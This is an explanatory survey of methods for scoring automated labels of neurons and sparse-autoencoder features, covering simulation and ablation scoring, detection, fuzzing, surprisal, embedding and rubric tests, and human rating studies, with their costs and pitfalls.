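$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

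Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, a set of next-token probabilities at each position. The output is $m(x, n=s(x))$ when the predictions replace the activations of neuron $n$, and $m(x, n=\mu)$ when the neuron's average activation replaces them. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the positions. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one that changes the output as much as the constant average does, and negative for one that changes it more.

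This test needs calibrated predictions, because a neuron that normally ranges from 0 to 0.5 would disrupt the model if it output 8. The least-squares line for converting predictions to the neuron's scale has slope $r\,\sigma_a/\sigma_{\hat a}$, so when the correlation is low, the converted predictions shrink towards the neuron's average activation.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. On random text, most labels had ablation scores very close to 0, which low correlations may explain. After least-squares scaling, predictions that correlate at $r$ with the real activations reduce squared error by a fraction $r^2$ compared with always predicting the average activation. If the disturbance to the output is proportional to squared error, the ablation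 score should be about $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.15 would give a score of only about 0.02. Later work on image models found a quadratic relationship between the two scores.

### From neurons to SAE features and images

The method needs only one number per token, so it works the same way for SAE features as for neurons. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used it for their SAE, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

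Simulation scoring needed more adaptation for images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) wanted a simulator that could judge how well any phrase fits any image, roughly as a person would. They also wanted the simulator and the explainer to be different models, because when GPT-4 does both jobs, the explainer can misuse a word and still score well if the simulator makes the same mistake.

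They chose SigLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into vectors that it can compare. The estimated probability that concept $c$ is present in image $x$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x) + \alpha\beta\big)$$

where $E_T(c)$ and $E_I(x)$ are the vectors for the phrase and the image, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng set the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the probabilities matched human annotations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a label that names one concept, this probability is the simulated activation. SigLIP has to process each image only once, however many labels there are to test, so they could score every label on 10,000 images. That made a random-only test practical.

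For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, labels from three earlier methods had low average correlations of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng's labels averaged 0.38. Each is a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as a large weight on "dog" plus a smaller one on "pet", and the simulator adds up the concepts' probabilities with those weights. The comparison is a little uneven, because a sum with fitted weights has more freedom to match the activations than a single phrase. Their best labels also came from a smaller model in the simulator's own family, SigLIP, so shared errors might have raised the scores. However, these labels kept their advantage when scored with a simulator from another model family.

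Longer labels helped partly because the earlier methods used only the strongest activations. One ResNet-50 neuron was most active on snow and skiing but also responded, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals, which a label based on its top images leaves out. Weaker activations also affect the model's predictions, since the top 0.2% of images accounted for only about 1.5% of the average neuron's effect on them.

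Ablation scores were low throughout, at no more than about 0.02 for the earlier labels and 0.07 for the best new ones.

### Transluce's trained simulator

In 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). They wanted to write many candidate labels for each neuron and keep the best, which meant running the simulator many more times than Bills and colleagues had. Even all-at-once prediction was too slow for this, because it uses a large model and long prompts with solved examples.

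Choi and colleagues therefore trained a smaller simulator. It takes a label and a plain piece of text and, at each token, predicts an activation level from 0 to 10 instead of the next word. The training data were labels, text and real activations for about 2,000 neurons. Accurate labels would have been ideal, but producing them was the goal of the project, so the team trained twice. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidate labels, used it to score the candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the second simulator on the highest-scoring labels.

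The test set for each neuron contained 20 top-activating excerpts and 5 random ones. For one neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", five candidate labels scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. An explainer that wrote only one label could easily have produced one of the last three, making the neuron look unexplainable. Choi and colleagues also trained their explainer on the highest-scoring labels, then had it write 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative activations. The whole project cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

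Keeping the best of 25 labels might favour those that fit the test excerpts by luck. Rescoring the labels of 100 neurons on fresh excerpts to check for this changed the average score by only 0.04.

For the same 100 neurons, a member of the team wrote labels by hand and could revise them after seeing their scores. The results depended heavily on which simulator did the scoring:

| Simulator | Machine-written labels | Human-written labels |
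|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted only, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The machine-written labels scored higher with both simulators. The absolute scores for identical labels differ by more than 0.2 between simulators, so a score of 0.6 from one simulator can't be compared with a score of 0.4 from another. These averages also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15, because the subject model, the excerpts and the simulator were all different.

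Training a simulator also introduces a risk. Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would never guess, and then give higher scores to labels that are less clear to people. Training on labels that an earlier simulator had selected could strengthen such links. The machine advantage is smaller under the untrained simulator (0.04 against 0.06), which is consistent with a mild effect of this kind, but with 100 neurons the difference may be noise.

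### Simulators in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 design for images has changed little. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) and *LINE* (2026) both use SigLIP as their simulator. *Beyond Top Activations* also scores labels built with "and", "or" and "not" by combining the probabilities of the concepts. *DUNE* (2026) uses a newer version of SigLIP, with a small model to help choose the label and a larger one to test it on held-out images.

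Researchers now often use simulation scoring to compare explainers for language models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe features directly and scores their labels on 1,550 SAE features held out from training. Some of the new labels scored higher than the reference labels the explainers were trained on. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies the same score to neurons with several meanings.

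Papers may use the same method name for different calculations. Van der Ben and colleagues use Google's Gemini Flash as a simulator and describe its output as token-level activations. But in their published prompt, they ask it for only one number per text, estimating how strongly the feature would activate on that text. A score computed this way can't show whether the label identifies the right word within a passage. In the six-token example, the simulator would correctly mark the text as activating under both labels.

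Chen tested several kinds of simulator on identical material. One was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen asked it a separate question about each token, with ten possible answers ranging from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance", and took the weighted average as in the original method. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, with GPT-4's labels and OpenAI's excerpts, Jev averaged 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's original simulations. When Chen compared only the ranking of the activations, Jev scored 0.074 and GPT-4 scored 0.083, so Jev isn't clearly the better simulator.

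A useful part of Chen's design is the control. Each simulator also received labels shuffled between features, and a simulator that really uses the label should then score close to 0. The table shows average scores for 49 SAE features from GPT-2, on ordinary web text:

| Simulator | Right label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with OpenAI's all-at-once prompt | 0.194 | 0.019 |

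Even an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training thus gets information from labels, though less than Jev does. Two small open models of the same type as Jev had average scores of 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons, no better than with shuffled labels. Anyone using them without the control might have concluded that GPT-4's labels were worthless.

The all-at-once method can also fail because software usually returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes none of these is a number. With the 20 most likely tokens, this happened at one or more positions in 21 of the first 100 excerpts Chen ran. After Chen raised the limit to 100 tokens, 88 of 11,590 excerpts still failed.

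### What a low score can mean

A low simulation score can come from a bad label, a weak simulator or a feature that has no short description. Suppose the six-token example used the correct label, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*". A good simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 and score 0.93. The score is below 1 because the label doesn't account for one "stop" activating the feature twice as strongly as the other. A weak simulator might predict 10 for every "stop" regardless of context, giving 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 and a score of 0.65, which is lower than the wrong labels scored earlier.

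A tester can check whether the label is at fault by keeping the simulator and trying other labels. The score for Transluce's "ab" neuron rose from 0.01 to 0.86 this way, so the simulator and the neuron were evidently fine. Trying a stronger simulator on the same label tests the simulator. The shuffled-label control shows whether the simulator uses labels at all, but it can't show whether the simulator can predict activations from the particular label being tested. A model may do this well for "days of the week" and fail on a label about a rare programming language.

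A simulation score can be low because the activations are wrong. When Chen recomputed the activations of SAE features without the special token that should come at the start of a GPT-2 input, their median correlation with the published values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included. Even a perfect label and a perfect simulator would have scored close to zero against the activations computed without the token.

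It is hardest to establish that a feature has no short description, because someone may still think of a better label. The evidence is stronger when many candidate labels score poorly with a simulator that does well on other features. Agreement between different explainers also helps. In Transluce's comparison, neurons whose human-written labels scored poorly tended to have machine-written labels that scored poorly too. But both explainers saw the same top-activating excerpts, so both could have missed a simple pattern that appears only in weaker activations.

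## Cheaper automated tests: detection, fuzzing and rubrics

In simulation scoring, a model predicts a feature's activation at every token, although a typical SAE feature is inactive on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier that should let a reader tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. A model can do this by outputting one digit per passage, so the same budget covers many more test passages.

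### Why on or off may be enough

Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose we know only when a feature is active, and we predict its average active value $m$ there and 0 everywhere else. If the feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and its active values have standard deviation $s$, this prediction captures

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2+s^2}$$

of the variance in the activations. For a rare feature this is close to $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, which is 80% if $s$ is half of $m$ and 50% if the two are equal. So Paulo and colleagues are right that on or off can capture most of what there is to predict, as long as the active values don't vary too widely. In the six-token example, where the active values were 8 and 4, the share is 0.86. Its square root is the 0.93 that a good simulator scored with the correct label.

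### Four tests

**Detection** is the simplest test. The scorer gets the label and five shuffled passages, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. The score is the share of correct answers. In one of the prompt's solved examples, the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, and the right answer is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to say which word activates the feature, so a label that describes the right kind of text can score well even if it gets the word wrong.

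**Fuzzing** checks the words. Each passage arrives with some tokens marked, and the scorer answers whether every marked token fits the label. In its 2024 version, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range. It marked the active tokens in five of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The scorer failed badly at rejecting the wrongly marked passages, which EleutherAI found worrying because random marks ought to be easy to spot. (The marks can also give away the answer to someone who hasn't read the label, as Chen found.)

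**Surprisal** scoring asks no question at all. It uses a base language model, one trained only to continue text, and measures how much the label helps it predict the passage. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, the value is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is the stock label "Various unrelated sentences". A label about banking should make a passage about deposit insurance more probable and leave one about football no more probable than before. The score is the AUC of these values, comparing activating with non-activating passages.

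**Embedding** scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters converts the label and every passage into vectors, and the test measures how similar each passage's vector is to the label's. The score is again the AUC. A model with 7 billion parameters did little better.

### Costs and the standard design

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, using either the open model Llama 70B or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

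| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring costs about $50. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher, so Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing detection on Llama with simulation on Claude. On that comparison, detection is more than 50 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation. The real gap is larger because the all-at-once method can't be used with closed models such as Claude.

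Their standard design uses 200 passages per feature, which doubles these prices. Of these, 100 activate the feature, with ten from each tenth of its activation range, and the other 100 don't activate it. EleutherAI's earlier estimate of $1,300 for 1.5 million features was much lower, partly because its token counts for scoring covered only five passages per feature.

### When the tests disagree

Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, while detection scores had only 0.44. Detection agreed better with embedding (0.71), and embedding agreed best with surprisal (0.79). Fuzzing and simulation mostly test whether a label picks out the right tokens, and the other three lean towards the right passages. Paulo and colleagues describe four features on which the tests gave very different verdicts:

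| Label, shortened | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| URLs containing query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Verbs, prepositions and adverbs of direction or movement | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

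The first feature is active on words such as "is" in certain sentences. When the word is marked, the scorer can easily identify it as a linking verb. But most English passages contain a linking verb, and the label doesn't specify which linking verbs activate the feature, so detection does no better than chance.

With the URL feature, the fuzzing scorer only has to tell marked links from marked text that isn't a link. A simulator has to predict which parts of the link are active, and the label doesn't specify them. The label would be good enough for finding passages with such links, but not for predicting activations inside them.

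The third feature is active on the word "plus", which the simulator finds easily. But an embedding mainly reflects what a passage is about, and these passages are about installation costs, potato bread and Wonder Woman, so their embeddings don't resemble that of a label about conjunctions. For the fourth feature, most of the activating passages mention motion, so their embeddings do resemble the label's, but the simulator marked the wrong words. In one passage it marked "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down".

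Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label names the right tokens but leaves out the context those tokens need to activate the feature. If there is money for only one test, fuzzing is arguably the best choice, since it also came closest to human ratings in their study.

### Labels that fail on weak activations

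Testing labels on passages from the whole activation range reveals errors on weaker activations that testing on top examples would miss. When the explainer saw only a feature's strongest examples, its labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, against 0.77 when the examples came from the whole range. The detection medians were closer, at 0.72 and 0.74. The two sets of labels differed more than these medians suggest, because those written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but lost accuracy faster as activations got weaker.

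For example, from one feature's strongest examples, the explainer labeled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label written from them included these words. This broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the buffer label scored 0.80 and 0.74. A test on the strongest examples alone would have been unlikely to reveal the difference.

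A wider range of examples doesn't always produce a better label. For a feature about food and leftovers, random examples led the explainer to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The label from the top examples scored 0.89 on both.

### SAEBench's 14 passages

Benchmarks have adopted detection because it takes little compute, usually with far fewer passages. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests each label on 14 passages: ten random ones, the two that activate the feature most, and two more sampled with a preference for strong activations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.

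One feature's score can therefore take only 15 values, about 0.07 apart. A judge could score 10/14, or 0.71, without reading the label by always answering "inactive". A judge that gets 12 passages right scores 0.86, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 0.57 to 0.98, which includes 0.71. The standard error is about 0.09, compared with 0.025 for the same accuracy on 200 passages.

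The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. It is 0.86 whether the label misses two of the four activating passages or wrongly accepts two of the ten random ones, although recall is only one half in the first case.

Karvonen and colleagues built the benchmark to compare whole SAEs, and 14 passages are more defensible for that purpose. They average scores over 1,000 features per SAE, which reduces the error from passage sampling to about 0.003. This averaging does not reduce the error in a single feature's score, which matters to anyone using that score to accept or reject the feature's label.

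### Grades and bands instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a label that nearly fits from one that doesn't fit at all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a label fits the highlighted text in an activating passage. A 0 means the label is irrelevant to the whole passage. A 1 means it is only vaguely related, or related to something away from the highlighted text. A 2 means it is loosely related to the highlighted text or related to nearby words, and a 3 means it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

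Templeton and colleagues had Claude grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they looked easy to interpret. The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, and the fit declined as activations weakened. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, responded weakly to other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. To explain the decline, the team suggests that weak activations might signal low confidence or a related idea, that the SAE might have separated its features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

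Like recall, the rubric does not penalize labels that are too broad, because every graded passage activates the feature. A label such as "famous structures" could get good grades on every passage about the bridge, even if the feature did not respond to the Eiffel Tower. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had more difficulty measuring whether a feature responds reliably to text that fits its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature was strongly active each time.

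In a newer variant, a model predicts how strongly a feature responds to a document, but not at which token. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to build a detector from features with reliable labels. They sort documents into bands by each feature's highest activation, with a separate band for documents in which it is inactive. One of Google's Gemini models writes the label from 10 documents, then uses the label to predict the band of each of 50 documents. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bands, so placing an inactive document in the top band lowers the score much more than confusing two neighbouring bands. Dugan and colleagues call this a simulation score, although it involves no token-by-token prediction.

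Dugan and colleagues found some evidence that the score measures something useful. They had a model rewrite documents to remove what a label described, then compared the effect on the detector with the effect of switching the feature off. In one of their detectors, which used only features scoring above 0.7, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the lowest-scoring quarter of features and 0.87 across the highest-scoring quarter. However, if the 50 documents are spread evenly over many bands, only a few are inactive, so the test has few opportunities to show that a label is too broad.

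### Choosing the non-activating passages

How hard detection is depends largely on the passages that don't activate the feature. Random ones are easy to reject. In the invented corpus from the first section, where "stop" appears 900 times per million tokens without activating the feature, a random passage of 32 tokens has about a 3% chance of containing such a case. The table shows the detection scores that a perfect scorer would give in the standard design, assuming that each activating passage contains a single "stop":

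| The 100 non-activating passages | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after *don't*" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Half random, half with "stop" in other contexts | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All with "stop" in other contexts | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The broad label looks almost perfect when tested with random passages, but its accuracy falls to chance with difficult ones. The high score on random passages is the same failure that balanced accuracy has on rare features, since accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when the two halves of the test are the same size.

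Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but random passages remain common. SAEBench uses ten per feature, and so do van der Ben and colleagues.

One way to find harder passages is to look for text that activates a similar feature, meaning one whose SAE direction is close to that of the tested feature. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but put the results in an appendix, because its method didn't fully account for similar features being active together. A passage that activates a similar feature is a fair counterexample only if the tested feature is inactive on it.

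Another way is to choose passages by similarity in meaning, which McCann regards as a test for labels that are too broad. McCann also suggests correcting a label's detection score by dividing it by the number of features that share the label, which requires no new passages. That would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, which seems too harsh for a label that may be true of all 101 features.

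Difficult passages are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test, so a label that fails on them may still be accurate enough for searching a typical document collection. It helps to run the test twice, once with random passages and once with difficult ones. A label that does well on the random passages and poorly on the difficult ones probably has the right topic but lacks the detail that distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

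## Human rating studies: what raters see and what they found

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all rely on a model to apply the label. People can also apply it, and when Bricken and colleagues evaluated their SAE in 2023, they trusted no metric more than human judgement. But raters do different tasks in different studies, and some of the best-known studies don't test a written label at all.

| Task | What the rater sees | What a good result shows |
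|---|---|---|
| Judging a label | The label and the inputs that activate the feature most | The label fits the strongest activations |
| Rating interpretability | Activating examples without a label | A person can find a pattern in them |
| Predicting activations | The label and a new input | The label helps people tell when the feature is active |
| Writing a label | Activating examples | How good a label a person can write, once someone scores it |

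### Judging labels against the top examples

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) tested an automatic method that labels neurons in image classifiers with words from a list of 20,000 common English words. They sampled about 1,500 neurons from two classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, taking 200 at random from each of five layers per classifier, or every neuron if a layer had fewer than 200. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, saw each neuron's label next to the ten images that activated it most. Three workers per neuron rated how much they agreed with the label, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

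The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". In an earlier study, two evaluators answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for 50 random neurons per layer. Oikarinen and Weng scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average was 0.655.

| Layer | Crowd, ResNet-18 | Crowd, ResNet-50 | Two evaluators, ResNet-18 | Two evaluators, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (earliest) | 3.83 | 3.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
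| layer1 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| layer2 | 3.56 | 3.41 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| layer3 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| layer4 (latest) | 3.71 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The differences between layers are easier to interpret than the overall averages. The crowd workers rated only the labels that CLIP-Dissect chose, so we don't know what a wrong label would have scored. If workers tend to be agreeable, a label from another neuron might also score close to 3. Some low ratings are probably for neurons that no short label fits, since the neurons were sampled at random.

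Oikarinen and colleagues showed that ratings of top examples also measure recall alone. In the smaller study, evaluators were supposed to answer "maybe" if a label was accurate but too generic. They saw no images on which the neuron was inactive, so they could only guess whether a label was too generic.

A single rating can also conflate what activates a feature with what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, two annotators rated 40 features on three five-point scales: how well the labels fitted the feature's inputs, how well they fitted its effects on the output, and how plausible the account of its function was.

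### Rating how interpretable a feature looks

In Bricken and colleagues' study, one person did all the rating: Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper, who didn't know which items were SAE features and which were neurons. For each one, Jermyn formed an interpretation from the activating examples and from the tokens that the feature made more likely, then gave points on a rubric:

| Question | Points |
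|---|---|
| How confident are you in your interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How consistent are the strongly active tokens with it? | 0–5 |
| How consistent are the tokens that the feature makes more likely? | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens are inconsistent, does the size of the effect separate them from the consistent ones? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the fourth question applies only if the third gets less than full marks.

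Bricken and colleagues divided each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for the SAE features' intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The team regarded features scoring above 8 as quite interpretable, but called this a very subjective judgement. An interval gets exactly 8 points when the rater is fully confident in a pattern that fits every active token, so a higher score also requires some specificity or a sensible effect on the output.

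One rater's habits are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. But another person might have been stricter throughout, so the 12 means little outside this study. The team excluded the 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features that were never or almost never active, so the results don't cover them.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of SAE, where any difference was likely to be much smaller. They tested whether features from their Gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from estimating how strongly, were as interpretable as those from a standard SAE. Five raters assessed 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven assessed 192 from Gemma-7B. The study was double-blind, and raters saw the features in random order without knowing which SAE had produced them. For each feature,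 they looked for an explanation, particularly of the examples that activated it most strongly, and wrote down any they found. They then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

For each layer and part of the model, each rater assessed one feature from each kind of SAE (one Gemma rater assessed two). This gives 171 pairs of ratings. With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the mean difference is

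$$\bar d = \frac{1}{171}\sum_{i=1}^{171}(g_i - b_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the rating of the Gated feature in pair $i$ and $b_i$ is the rating of the standard one. A strict rater lowers both ratings in a pair, so strictness largely cancels out.

The mean difference was 0.13 in favour of Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the data many times. They also ran a one-sided Wilcoxon-Pratt signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those favouring Gated SAEs outweigh the rest.

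| Data | 90% confidence interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |

If Gated features were no more interpretable than standard ones, a result this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features are at least comparable, without claiming that they are better. That seems right, since the combined interval makes it unlikely that they are worse. Their advantage could be anything from zero to about a quarter of the step between "maybe" and "yes".

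A high interpretability rating means that a person found a pattern, but it doesn't validate the feature's written label. For example, a rater could easily spot the pattern in the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and answer "yes", even if the explainer had wrongly labelled the feature "the word *stop*". Nobody in these two studies tested how well the rater's own description fitted new text, either.

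### Checking whether similar text activates the feature

A feature can look interpretable and still be inactive on much of the text that fits its apparent pattern. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activated a feature and had it write ten similar texts. They call the share of these texts that activate the feature its sensitivity. They left labels out of the prompt because including machine-written ones in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They believe some of the labels were too general.

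Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The low sensitivities could have been due to poor imitations written by GPT-4.1-mini, so Tian and colleagues ran a blinded study with 102 items, all from features that scored at least 0.9. Each item showed several activating examples and one new text, which the annotator rated as "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

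| New text | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one item "unrelated" |
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable", 96% at least "closely related" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The imitations were nearly as convincing as real examples (79% versus 83%), which supports the conclusion that the features were unreliable. Without the real examples as a control, 79% might look like a poor result. But there were only 24 real examples, so the 83% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 93%.

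Low sensitivity limits how precise a label can be. Suppose a feature is active on only one in five of the texts that people can't tell apart from its real examples. Any label that describes the examples will then fit many texts that don't activate the feature, however carefully someone words it. The only way out would be to find a distinction that both GPT-4.1-mini and the annotators had missed. The problem seems to get worse in larger SAEs: average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. (These averages leave out rare features and those that often stopped activating when their examples were shortened.)

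### Predicting activations from a label

Asking people to predict activations tests the label itself, and every answer is either right or wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to label SAE features, and had three annotators judge 50 features each. The annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the text more likely to activate the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other did not activate it at all. The study compared five sources of labels, including Neuronpedia and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to explain another model's activations.

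Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50. If annotators know the answer for a share $k$ of the features and guess on the rest, their expected accuracy is $s = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2s - 1$. The last column applies this correction.

| Source of labels | Average correct out of 50 | Share known, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
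| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |

The annotators gave 131 correct answers out of 150 with SAEExplainer's labels and 122 with Claude's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 38-answer gap between SAEExplainer and Neuronpedia is much too large to be due to chance.

This task can expose labels that are too broad or too narrow. If the choice is between "won't stop" and "bus stop", the annotator has to guess when given the label "the word *stop*", which fits both texts, or "*stop* after *don't*", which fits neither.

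Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked five medical experts to predict whether passages would activate SAE features from a system that searches medical documents. For each of 30 features, the experts read a description and one passage, then rated whether the passage would activate the feature, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half of the passages did. The average of the five ratings correlated at 0.81 with the true answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. All three errors were activating passages that the experts rejected. Because the study used only one passage per feature, it tests the labels as a group and can't show whether any particular label is good.

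People need to judge many inputs to assess a single label. *Beyond Top Activations* collects such judgments from crowd workers and uses them to estimate each label's correlation with its neuron. The workers earned five cents per task, which took about 15 seconds, or roughly $12 an hour.

### Writing a label to compete with the machine's

Comparing machine-written labels with labels that people write from the same examples, using the same scorer for both, can reveal patterns that the machine missed. OpenAI found in 2023 that people's labels were better than GPT-4's, but in Transluce's comparison a year later, the machine-written labels scored slightly higher.

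Some studies have people do the scoring too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants looked at the five top images for an SAE feature and described what it responded to. They then predicted its activation as low, medium or high on 16 patches in each of ten other images, five top-activating and five random. The study covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for bodies of water, because these took participants 25 minutes on average. This design tests whether people can learn a feature from examples. It is a weaker test of the written labels, because participants could use details they remembered from the images but hadn't written down.

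Human-written labels aren't a perfect standard either. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early ResNet-152 neuron "underwater", although Oikarinen and Weng think it probably responds to the colour blue. People who had described the neuron for an earlier project made the same mistake. Human labels can also be too brief to distinguish similar features. In the expert-labelled collection McCann examined, labels averaged 2.98 words.

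### Choices that change the results

**Blinding**, or hiding the source of each item from raters, reduces the risk of bias and matters most when ratings are a matter of opinion. Jermyn had reason to hope that the SAE features would do well, and the Gated SAE raters were the paper's authors or their colleagues. Authors also helped annotate the texts in Tian and colleagues' study. Even with blinding, raters can sometimes guess the source from the item itself. For example, a neuron active on a mixture of citations, dialogue and Korean text doesn't look much like a typical SAE feature. *SAEExplainer* hid the names of the labelling methods and shuffled the order of the questions, though annotators might still recognise a method by its style. In prediction tasks, a rater who favours one method can do little to help it, because the activations determine the right answer.

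Selecting features with high interpretability scores can greatly improve results. Bouchacourt and Brison drew their 30 features at random from the 60 with the best scores. In their automated test on a wider set of features, the average correlation was only 0.44, so the experts would probably have done worse with typical labels. Tian and colleagues had a better reason to choose high-scoring features, since they wanted to know whether features that seem interpretable can still be unreliable. Their 79% therefore applies only to such features. Removing participants can also improve results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* left out people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific, some of whom may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

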